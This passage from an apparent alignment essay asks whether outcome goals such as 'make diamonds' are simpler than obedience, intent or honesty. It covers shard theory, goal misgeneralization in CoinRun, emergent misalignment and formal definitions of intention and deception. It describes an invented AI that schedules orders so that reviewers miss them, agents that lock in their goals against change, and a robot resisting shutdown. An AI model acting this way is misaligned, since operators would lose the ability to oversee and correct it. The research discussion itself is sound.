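In the toy picture, a pointer means something like "go for that". Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on this picture, and it leaves out at least three things that a working pointer needs.

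A goal that points to the network's concept of "diamond" has to keep pointing to it as training continues. Further training can change the patterns that represent the concept. If they change and the pointer doesn't, the goal becomes whatever the old patterns now represent. Training could adjust the pointer along with the concept, but only if a wrong pointer lowered the reward. A system that behaves well merely to get diamonds later gets the same reward whatever its pointer refers to, so the reward wouldn't correct the pointer.

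The goal also has to be actual diamonds rather than the network's estimate of how much diamond there is. A goal of keeping the network's own diamond detector active would lead to fakes and tampering, much as rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would. To make real diamonds, the network has to choose between plans by how much diamond it predicts each would produce. Obedience also requires choosing plans by their predicted outcomes, because otherwise a system could aim to believe that its operator is satisfied. If the optimizer already compares predicted outcomes, neither goal requires an extra mechanism for this.

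Finally, the goal needs a scope, because a detector for gold coins doesn't determine whether to collect them today or forever. Hubinger thinks that extending a short-term goal to the long term is a small modification, since the system can already plan. Removing a time limit may well be easy. However, a system that handles one request after another already represents the current request, so a goal limited to that request could be just as short to specify. "As much as possible, forever" also brings back the problems of infinite totals and plans that always do better by waiting.

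Hubinger counts the ambiguity of "whatever the developers want" against that goal, but "gold coins" is ambiguous too. It could mean coins in a game, pictures of coins, the number of coins or the weight of gold. He doesn't need to count this against the gold-coin goal, because a system that pursued any of these versions could see the benefit of behaving well in training. Obedience requires the right pointer to what the developers want, so the gold-coin goal's advantage is that almost any version of it will do. A developer who wanted a system to make real diamonds wouldn't have that advantage. They would have to exclude fakes, pictures and tampering, just as someone training for obedience has to exclude obedience to whoever happens to be giving instructions.

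### Do smarter systems end up with simpler goals?

A system's goals might also get simpler after it acquires them. One argument for this starts from the idea that intelligence is largely compression, as when Newton's laws replace a separate table of positions for each planet. If a system keeps finding shorter ways to represent the world, and it represents its goals too, those goals may also get shorter. The simplest goals would probably score many small pieces of the world separately and add up the scores, with no limits on place or time. Ordinary rewards might not prevent this, since a system that behaves well only as a means to another goal can keep behaving well as that goal changes.

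The diamond count has this form, since it scores carbon atoms one at a time. Nobody can check for consent or obedience one cubic nanometre at a time, so if this argument is right, goals like diamond do have an advantage over those goals, which the arithmetic about pointers had seemed to rule out.

But a shorter description can specify the same goal. Suppose a system recognizes diamonds with a list of a thousand tests and then learns about their crystal structure. It can replace the list with one line and still pursue the same stones. Similarly, a better theory of mind might shorten the description of "what the operator intends" without changing what the system does.

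Defenders of the argument can answer that an old goal sometimes needs a longer description. Once jade turns out to be two minerals, a collector has to want "nephrite or jadeite" and decide whether any other mineral that looks similar counts. Wanting only nephrite, or any hard green stone, would be simpler, but either would change the goal.

The pressure that simplifies beliefs might not affect goals, because goals don't have to match any facts. The usual answer is that beliefs and goals aren't sharply separate, since wanting something is close to believing that it would be good, and that an agent with many conflicting goals has trouble acting at all.

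Compression also has drawbacks. Chemists could in principle derive a compound's properties from quantum mechanics, but they keep tables because looking things up is faster. An intelligent system might likewise add short principles to its detailed knowledge without discarding the details. People also seem to want more varied things than dogs do, and dogs more than worms, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument.

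Another objection is that an agent has a reason to keep its goals from changing, since its future self would otherwise stop working for what it wants now. It might accept a clumsier way of thinking to prevent that. This objection doesn't weaken as the agent gets more intelligent, but it assumes that the agent notices the change and can resist it. Neither side has measured how much a goal would shrink, so the argument shows at most that simplification is possible. If goals did simplify, hydrogen would again be a better guess than diamond.

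### How small a change redirects a network?

Researchers have measured how little they need to change in a real network to alter its behaviour broadly. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiments, researchers trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained undisclosed security holes. Afterwards, some of the models gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

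Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied how much of the network this training could change. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In some runs they updated every parameter, and in others they trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters whose size depends on a number called its rank. Changing a 5,000 by 5,000 table of parameters freely requires adjusting 25 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter changes the table using one column and one row, or 10,000 numbers, and a rank-64 adapter uses 64 times as many.

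They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code, collected 800 responses in each condition, and had another language model judge the answers. They also measured whether training had moved the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, toward a "persona direction" associated with misaligned answers. A cosine of 0 means no such movement.

| What training could change | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
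|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Every parameter | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The smallest adapter produced the most general misbehaviour. It was also worse at its training task, writing insecure code 1.4 per cent of the time compared with 5.4 per cent at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so training strengthens one of the model's existing personas that happens to fit the examples. With more capacity, training can produce behaviour specific to insecure code.

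This is roughly what we would expect if pointing at an existing concept takes little capacity. When capacity is scarce, training reuses a concept the network already represents, even if it is much broader than the examples require. Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo and colleagues had already described broad misalignment as the solution that fits the training data better. Their own results suggest that this depends on the training method's capacity.

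This pattern doesn't always hold. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. Updating every parameter in the large model on harmful medical advice still produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt also note that updating every parameter on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. They suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misbehaviour among GPT-4o's concepts, but they can't measure this.

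The apparent purpose of the examples also mattered. Drake and Eberstadt added a sentence to each training example to present the insecure code as requested for a legitimate security exercise. With a rank-32 adapter, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to none. Writing insecure code for such an exercise doesn't match a malicious persona, so strengthening that persona was presumably no longer an easy way to fit the data.

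An even smaller intervention adds a direction to the network's activations while it runs. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activations over answers that show a trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't. Chen and colleagues called the results persona vectors. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, such a vector has about 5,000 numbers, which is a hundred times Carlsmith's 50 but about a six-millionth of the number of parameters.

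Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its original training. About 2.8 per cent of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1 per cent for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 per cent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore accounts for some of the behaviour, but not all of it.

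Their measurements also suggest how stable a concept's direction might be. When they repeated the insecure-code training from different random starts, the directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so the direction moved somewhat but remained recognizable. The directions from insecure code and medical advice had a cosine of only about 0.27, and other pairs of training topics gave 0.12 or less. "Misaligned persona" seems to name several partly related directions, so locating one of them wouldn't reliably locate the others.

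### Steering a network doesn't show that it has a goal

The usual evidence for a goal is that something pursues the same result by different routes, including in unfamiliar situations. Someone who wants to get to work, for example, will take the car if the bus is cancelled. The tests above scored single answers to questions and put no obstacles in the model's way, so a hostile answer could mean that the model wants something harmful, or only that it is producing the kind of text a hostile character would write.

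Stronger steering also doesn't behave like stronger motivation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes experiments that added steering vectors for various personas at strengths from 1 to 20. For most personas, the trait became more noticeable at first and then less so, while the coherence of the answers fell steadily toward zero. If a larger vector simply made an agent want something more, we would expect the agent to pursue it more effectively, at least up to a point. But large vectors probably push the network into states it never encountered in training, so the incoherence doesn't rule out a goal.

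A direction may also affect something other than the trait it is named after. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that encouraged them to make things up, while adding a hallucination vector to their activations. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should not have to build it in, and researchers can then remove the vector. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, strong steering left hallucination at 77 per cent. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72 to 4 per cent, so the vector affected refusals far more than hallucination.

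Tang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The training data seem to have weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. They ran each condition only once and gave no margins of error. Still, anyone who assumed this vector affected only hallucination would have been badly wrong.

Steering a model during training can have the opposite of the intended effect. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 per cent, with an increase in all three runs, while random directions caused no increase. They think that training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona. Pushing a model toward the persona while training it on insecure code produced no more broad misalignment than random directions did. So even if a direction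 changes a finished model's behaviour, developers may not be able to use it to control what a model learns to do.

All the traits in these experiments are ways of behaving, such as flattering people, making things up or being hostile, so they are closer to conduct goals than to a goal like making diamonds. The experiments suggest that a small change can be enough to switch on a broad pattern of conduct that a model already represents. They can't show that this takes a smaller change than switching on a desire for diamonds, because none of them tried to give a model a material goal.

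## Can training produce a diamond goal without a definition?

People come to want diamonds without learning what a covalent bond is. If an AI system could do the same, the difficulties with definitions and unreadable models would affect only programmers who tried to write the goal by hand. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) describes how fairly ordinary training might produce a system that makes many diamonds. He presents the plan as a story with invented details and doesn't think it is the most likely way for advanced AI to arrive.

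He also doesn't claim that it would produce a diamond maximizer. In a note from December 2022, he calls it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that optimizes one quantity such as diamonds. His agent can care about other things, as long as it makes lots of diamonds. The story tests only whether developers can choose what an AI pursues, so it counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone.

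### Turner's plan

The plan has five main steps:

1. Developers train a large network to predict images, text and other data, and then to imitate people doing tasks in a simulation. Some of these people walk toward diamonds because they want them. The network should end up with a concept of diamond, if diamond is the kind of concept that good world models share.
2. The developers put the network in charge of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. Each reward strengthens whatever led to it. Since the network already has the concept, one of the easiest changes is to add something like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it".
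3. They swap the diamond for other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the agent for approaching those. "Go to shiny objects" now loses reward. They do this early, before the agent knows about its training and could fake the right behaviour.
4. They set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, and each one ends beside a diamond. The agent may come to like winning at chess too, but diamonds are present at every reward, so its tendency to pursue them grows the most.
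5. The agent learns to plan and to understand its own training. It predicts that losing interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it takes precautions, such as returning to an earlier version of itself if its goals start to change.

Turner calls a tendency like the one in step 2 a shard. According to shard theory, an agent's values are a collection of such tendencies. Past rewards build them up, and certain situations activate them. His finished agent also has shards for power, games and reward, and a weak one for human approval. The shards eventually combine into one stable set of goals, in which diamonds have the most weight.

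Nobody in the story has to specify how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of carbon qualify. The agent aims for whatever is typical under its own concept of a diamond. A maximizer with such a loose concept might look for the easiest thing to make that qualified, but an agent that only has to make a lot of diamonds has less reason to. Turner also doubts that a smart agent would search for objects that fool its own concept. Someone who enjoys seeing friends doesn't arrange a convincing daydream about them instead, because they can tell in advance that no friends would be there.

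### What would the rewards teach?

The developers can penalize only the fakes they recognize. In the discussion of Turner's plan, Wentworth argued that this could make the plan fail. Suppose the agent earns 1,000 rewards, 990 for real diamonds and 10 for fakes good enough to fool everyone. A tendency to approach anything that looks like a diamond would earn all 1,000 rewards, ten more than a tendency to approach only real diamonds.

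Turner expects errors to matter roughly in proportion to how common they are, so the two tendencies would be about equally strong and the agent would want both things. Wentworth expects small advantages to compound. If every extra success doubled a tendency's relative strength, ten extra successes would multiply it by about a thousand (2¹⁰). The agent would then choose the fake whenever the two tendencies conflicted. Neither had measurements to settle this.

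Wentworth also noticed that the training rewards the agent for being near diamonds, not for increasing their number. An agent that cared only about how many diamonds exist would have no reason to walk up to one, so it would earn less reward than an agent that likes to be close to them. The training might even teach the agent to dislike diamonds that are far away. Wentworth suggested rewarding the agent for creating more diamond. Turner agreed that developers could add this reward, but thought that an agent strongly interested in acquiring diamonds would probably start making them anyway.

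Soares, whose MIRI report used diamond to show what AIXI's goals leave out, made a similar prediction in his reply to Turner. He expected the agent to learn to value things that went along with reward, such as glitter, stones cut in particular styles, and nearness to diamond. Turner asked why the agent would learn these instead of an interest in diamonds, rather than alongside it. He accepted that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways the plan could go wrong, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training would plausibly fix it.

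### Would the goal survive reflection?

Soares had two other objections. One was that training on diamonds produces a robot that steers toward diamonds, not general intelligence. If the developers add tasks that require harder thinking, the rewards will also strengthen whatever helped the agent think, such as an interest in understanding the world or in using its memory efficiently. Turner answered that his plan already includes such tasks, because developers can put a diamond at the end of any task that leaves room for great skill. He agreed that the agent would pick up other interests during training.

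The other objection is that these interests may not keep their relative strengths once the agent reflects on them. Someone might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. Similarly, the strongest tendency in training may not be the one that survives reflection.

Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any new set of goals it expected to yield fewer diamonds. He thought Soares's example was a special case, because the enjoyment and the unease directly oppose each other. Interests in diamonds and in making staples compete only for materials and energy, so the agent could divide its resources between them.

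This is a reasonable answer if diamonds already dominate the agent's decisions when it begins to reflect, but Soares doubts that they would. The argument also applies to other goals, because an agent that mostly liked being close to cut stones would protect that interest just as carefully.

Reflection can also change the agent's world model. One open question in Turner's post is what happens to an agent's interest in being "near" diamonds if it believes it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on many computers in a server farm. That interest may no longer apply to anything. This is an ontological crisis, and it can occur even when the goal is trained instead of written down.

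Soares's last complaint was that Turner had changed the problem. Yudkowsky's challenge was to aim a powerful reasoner at one chosen target, and an agent that makes some diamonds but spends resources on many other things doesn't meet it. Turner said that he hadn't claimed to meet it and thought it was the wrong problem to work on. So they more or less agree that this training wouldn't produce an agent whose only goal is diamond, even though that goal has the shortest description.

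*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) criticizes plans of this kind for not explaining when the agent should become able to protect its goals. The paper is mainly about training AI to have human values, but the same problem applies to diamonds. If the agent gains this ability too early, it will lock in crude goals from early training, and if it gains it too late, it may already have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Nobody knows how to recognize the right moment or bring it about.

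The tasks must also be the right difficulty. In the post's hypothetical example, a beginner learns chess only by playing Stockfish, an extremely strong program, and earns a reward for each piece captured. The beginner would learn to trade pieces but never to win.

Turner replied that he had already listed many of these questions as open. He wasn't convinced that success requires hitting a narrow window, and thought it quite plausible that good values form easily under the obvious choices. The author then asked how anyone would find out. Turner answered that a method can work without anyone knowing in advance that it will. That is true, but it doesn't much help a developer decide whether to use the method.

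### Taste and smell

Animals need no definition of sugar or fat to find them reliably, because their tongues and noses respond to particular molecules. These senses are harder to fool than sight. Films and games have replaced much of what people used to look at, but most food still contains real sugar and fat. This suggests giving the agent a sensor that responds to diamond itself, so that a picture of a diamond would be worthless to it, and letting it learn the rest from there.

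However, a tongue responds to whatever activates its receptors, so saccharin tastes sweet even though it provides no energy. Similarly, jewellers test for diamond with a probe that measures how quickly a stone conducts heat, but moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon, can also pass. An agent that got its rewards from the probe would have no reason to prefer diamond to moissanite, just as AIXI had no reason to prefer diamonds to pictures of them.

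An animal also uses up its food by eating it, so it can't get reward from the same chocolate bar over and over. Digestion then gives its body a second check on what it swallowed. A diamond sensor wouldn't use up the diamond, so the agent could hold one stone against it forever and keep getting reward. To make the agent accumulate diamonds, developers would have to reward the total amount, which a sensor that tests one stone at a time doesn't measure.

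People who like diamonds are a better example for Turner's purposes. He points out that some people acquire this interest without a precise reward system or any special genetic machinery for it. They usually lose interest in a stone when they learn it is glass, so they want more than a certain appearance. But some turn down laboratory-grown diamonds, which have the same crystal structure as mined ones. Their goal apparently includes where the stone came from, and perhaps its size, cut and price, which looks a lot like the bundle that Soares predicted.

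### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments with a much simpler target began before Turner's post. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, so the reward matches the intended goal exactly.

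Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They produced it in several games:

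| What earned the reward | What training looked like | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | Coin always at the right end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran to the right end |
| Cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line in a maze | No other object to choose | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
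| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

The agent might have been running to the end of the level to reach the wall there, since the coin had always been next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The network had learned to move right while predicting reward near the wall, although only reaching the coin had ever been rewarded.

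In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent probably got most of its coins because they happened to be in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

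### How much variety is enough?

A little variety in training can improve the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. The maze required more variety, as agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until it had varied over quite a large area.

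Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training. Their algorithm used 50 new levels, without any rewards, to generate two possible goals, reaching the right end and getting the coin. A person then compared two pictures and picked the coin. That choice supplied only one bit of information, which was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals without anyone choosing. The test covered only one game, and the algorithm belongs to the company where some of the researchers worked.

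*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the situations that would reveal the mistake are rare enough. For example, if the coin is not in its usual place in one level out of 10,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 per cent of the possible reward.

The alternative is to minimize the agent's worst regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets in a level and the most it could have got there. The agent that ignores the coin does very badly by this measure, however rare the level is. The paper proves that training that nearly minimizes worst regret is robust to this problem. But the levels that expose the wrong goal still have to be available, and the reward in them has to be correct. For diamonds, the method therefore wouldn't help with fakes that the developers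 can't recognize.

Turner's plan depends on a sequence of lessons, and there has been little research on how such sequences affect the goal an agent ends up with. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent's behaviour in new environments can be predicted from its training. It covers more than 100 training procedures and tests each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The dispute about timing lacks this kind of evidence, though the agents in the study are much simpler than Turner's.

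### Short goals and goals that training can identify

"Get the coin" is about as short as an outcome goal can be, but the agents learned "go right" instead. They did so because "go right" is also short and earned the same reward in every training level, not because "coin" hides a complicated definition. A goal's description length can help predict what training will produce only if it is compared with the lengths of the other goals that fit the same training.

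CoinRun is weaker evidence about Turner's plan. Its agents learned from the screen alone and had no earlier concept of a coin, while Turner's agent would already know what diamonds are. The original training also had nothing like the sapphires and chairs Turner includes to eliminate goals such as "go to shiny objects". Turner sees some support for shard theory in videos of these agents. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't address whether a network has learned to search for plans, so the results may not carry over to systems that do.

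Still, the same ambiguity could affect diamonds. Suppose that every diamond in training is cut, mined, larger than a pea and within reach. The agent's goal could include or leave out each of these features, which gives 2⁴ = 16 goals that all fit the training. The sapphires and chairs can't distinguish between these goals, because all 16 are about diamonds. To do that, the developers would also need to include rough, synthetic, tiny and distant diamonds. They can't choose examples to vary a feature they haven't thought of, or one that nobody has discovered yet, as with carbon-14 before anyone knew about neutrons.

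A preference for simple goals would help keep some of these features out of the agent's goal, since "diamond" is shorter than "large, cut, mined diamond". It wouldn't help with nearness if the agent is rewarded for approaching diamonds. An agent that wants to be near diamonds would then earn more reward than one that wants there to be more diamonds, so training would favour the first goal even if it took more bits to describe.

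## Do intent, norms and obedience hide more than diamond does?

The goal of making diamonds depends on decisions about bonds, time and risk that its short wording leaves out. Someone who believes outcome goals are simpler can accept this and reply that "what the operator intends" leaves far more unspecified.

One argument that intent, norms and obedience hide more complexity than diamond does concerns the operator's beliefs. A system with its own aims can usually advance them by changing things in the world, and its operator's beliefs are among the things it could change. An honest system has to leave those beliefs alone while freely changing everything else. Nobody can write a short formal description of where a person's beliefs are or what counts as tampering with them. Diamond has a short formal description, apart from some disputes about bonds. It is still not an easy goal, because nobody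 knows how to aim an AI at a precisely defined thing either.

Another argument is that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of a system's thoughts. For example, an AI that sends orders for experiments to a laboratory might have been trained to drop any thought about misleading people. It notices that the laboratory is slow to start on long orders. People are reviewing those orders, but the AI drops every thought about the reviewers. It then translates the problem into an abstract puzzle about points, links and costs, as it does with any hard problem. The solution is to send a dozen small orders first and the long one on a certain weekday, which in the real world gets the long order past the reviewers.

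Although the story is invented and its details are unlikely, no single step in it is deceptive, and the AI needs all of these techniques for honest work. A filter for deceptive thoughts would have to work in every notation the AI might invent. This is a strong objection to filtering thoughts, but a weaker one to the goal itself. A system could instead check whether a finished plan would leave the reviewers believing something false. That is a question about the world, just as it is a question about the world how much diamond a plan would make.

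*Simplifying Corrigibility* adds that part of corrigibility can't be written as a ranking of end states. It takes five requirements from a 2015 MIRI paper:

- The agent shuts down when someone properly asks it to.
- It doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown.
- It doesn't try to cause its own shutdown.
- It doesn't create new agents that lack these properties.
- Otherwise, it pursues some goal.

According to the post, this problem applies only to not preventing shutdown. The ban on dangerous new agents, for example, could be covered by a general preference for outcomes that do little damage and are easy to reverse, which would also stop the agent from steering an asteroid into the Earth. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in 100 years whether someone had been manipulated in 2032. The reply conceded that the tools for such a preference don't exist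 yet, so the problem may extend to honesty.

But a goal can be short even if no ranking of end states can express it. One example is "never press the red button", if pressing the button leaves no trace. We have to try defining goals about conduct to find out whether they hide more complexity than diamond does.

### "Do what the instruction means"

People usually give instructions to bring about an outcome, so a definition can start with what it means to intend one. In plain terms, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, supposing it were certain to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if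 the money had been coming anyway, but he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

Several cases require additions to this definition:

- Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and no single reason would be enough. The definition has to consider groups of outcomes.
- She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. To exclude that, the definition has to look for the smallest group that explains her choice.
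- A spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, but one submarine misses the signal and goes there by chance. The definition has to pick out the situations in which the spy made the difference.
- Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The definition has to depend on what Louis believed.

The full version concerns an agent that follows a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables O in a situation e if three conditions hold:

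1. There is a set of variables Y that includes all of O. Each variable in Y has its own set of situations, and for the variables in O that set includes e.
2. Some policy π′ in a reference set of alternatives satisfies

   E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y fixed),

   where E(U) is expected utility. "With Y fixed" means that each variable in Y, in its own situations, takes the value it would have had under π.
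3. No smaller choice of variables or situations satisfies condition 2.

For example, suppose a video app scores 1 when its user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, but would watch an addictive video in either case, so showing that video scores 1. The only alternative in the reference set is to show a comedy, which scores 0.5 on average. If drama fans were certain to watch whatever the app showed, showing a comedy would also score 1, so the app intentionally causes drama fans to watch. It doesn't intentionally cause comedy fans to watch, because they would have watched the comedy.

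On paper, this is about as long as Yudkowsky's definition of diamond. But it takes at least five things for granted:

- an agent that can choose between policies
- the agent's beliefs about what causes what
- the agent's utility function
- a way to work out what would have happened otherwise
- a reference set of alternative policies

Yudkowsky's definition takes nuclei and bonds for granted in the same way. However, a programmer can define a carbon nucleus once and use the definition for every atom in the universe, while beliefs and utilities differ from person to person. A definition of intent that starts from physics therefore needs a general procedure for finding a person's beliefs and utilities in their brain, and nobody has one. The formal definition is short only in a language that already has words for beliefs and utilities, just as the one-line diamond count is short in a language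 that already has words for nuclei and bonds.

### Compared with what?

The reference set is also harder to choose than it looks. Ward and colleagues started from the definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). One of that paper's examples is a philanthropist who can fund either five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either option costs 1 in total, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6, and he picks the first.

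He seems to intend to help both schools and clinics. But if the reference set includes the second programme, the definition implies that he didn't intend to help the clinics. If five schools were certain anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, so the schools alone explain his choice. If the only alternative is to do nothing, five certain schools are worth 5 and four certain clinics are worth 4, so neither reaches 8 by itself. Together they are worth 9, so he intended both.

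Doing nothing isn't always the right baseline, though. In another example, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Saving two people would ruin his new shoes, which he values slightly more than one life, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George. To conclude that he also intended to protect his shoes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include saving Tom and Jim in the reference set, because society sees it as the moral choice. His intention then depends partly on social norms, which vary.

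Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the bystander intended the collision but not the death. If it has one variable for both, he intended the death. Definitions of a chemical bond also disagree about some molecules, but nearly all of them agree about ordinary diamond, while the disagreement about intent extends to basic questions such as whether someone meant to kill a man.

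Definitions of intention still need corrections. Ward and colleagues point out that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intending a particular outcome, an app could intend its user to watch only when the user falls asleep with the app running. That would be the app's best outcome, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond also needed a correction, but only from three bonds to four.

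A perfect definition of intention still wouldn't capture what an instruction means. Suppose an operator tells a robot to throw out a box, not knowing that her passport is inside. She intends to get rid of the box. She isn't giving the instruction in order to keep her passport, because she would still want the box gone even if the passport were certain to be safe. A robot that did exactly what she intended would throw away her passport. A definition of what the instruction means would also have to cover what she takes for granted, which could be almost anything.

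Ward and colleagues offer a second definition. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it behaves differently once that outcome is certain. This could be much shorter in terms of physics, because an observer can apply it without knowing the agent's beliefs or utilities. For example, the CoinRun agents ignored a coin placed right in front of them and kept going to the end of the level, so they hadn't intended to get the coin. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, it told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin, so it had intended to get an ambulance there.

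But the behavioural definition can also give wrong answers. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree for an agent that always responds optimally and changes its behaviour only for a real gain. They think GPT-4 comes fairly close to this. The goal depends on the intentions of human operators, who often don't come close.

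### "Do not deceive"

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception that contains the definition of intention. One agent, S, deceives another, T, about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S doesn't believe the claim.

Belief is also a matter of behaviour. Someone believes a claim if they act as they would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

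In one of their games, an army is strong nine times in ten, and its enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 if it is not attacked. A weak army gains 1 by retreating, but the enemy attacks any army that retreats. If a weak army stands its ground, the enemy believes it is strong and does not attack, so the army gains 2. Standing its ground is therefore the better choice for a weak army, and all three conditions hold.

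The three conditions also hold in cases that nobody would call deception. Suppose a shopkeeper puts up a sale sign to get people to buy rings, and a customer buys one because she wrongly thinks that her sister's birthday is tomorrow. The shopkeeper intentionally caused her decision, her belief is false, and he doesn't share it because he has never heard of the sister. By this definition, he has deceived her about the birthday. The definition could easily be fixed by requiring that he intended her to have the false belief. But then magicians and bluffing poker players would also count as deceivers. Whether "do not deceive" should prohibit magic tricks and bluffs depends on what the people involved have agreed to.

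Other researchers define deception without referring to the system's intentions. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than seeking the truth. Another survey, *AI Deception* (2025), counts a signal as deceptive if it leads a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, though it describes the concept as an open question. Both definitions still refer to the beliefs of the person being misled.

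A much shorter rule would ban all influence on people's decisions. Sahbane and colleagues tested this by training agents as if they had no such influence. In the army game, the agent learned to be honest. In a second game, the agent could score only by influencing the other player, honestly or deceptively, so it learned nothing. The short rule is too broad because it also prevents teaching and honest persuasion. Training that instead used the full definition to reject deceptive policies produced honest and useful behaviour in both games, but it had to start from a policy already known to be safe.

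Definitions like these are hard to check in language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals. It isn't obvious which of two contradictory statements reflects the beliefs of a model that only talks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that none of the experimental designs it tested could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own.

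*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) observes that even after someone has defined cheese, it remains unclear what counts as *wanting* cheese. The same problem arises with "the system wants diamonds", so it affects diamond goals and conduct goals alike. Only conduct goals also have mental words inside the goal itself, as in "do what the operator wants".

### "Do not resist correction"

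One could define resistance to shutdown as intentionally keeping oneself switched on. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee robot that resists shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. It wouldn't resist if it were certain to stay on anyway, so it keeps itself on intentionally. But a robot that charges its battery also wouldn't bother to charge if it were certain to stay on, so a ban on resistance, defined this way, would prohibit charging.

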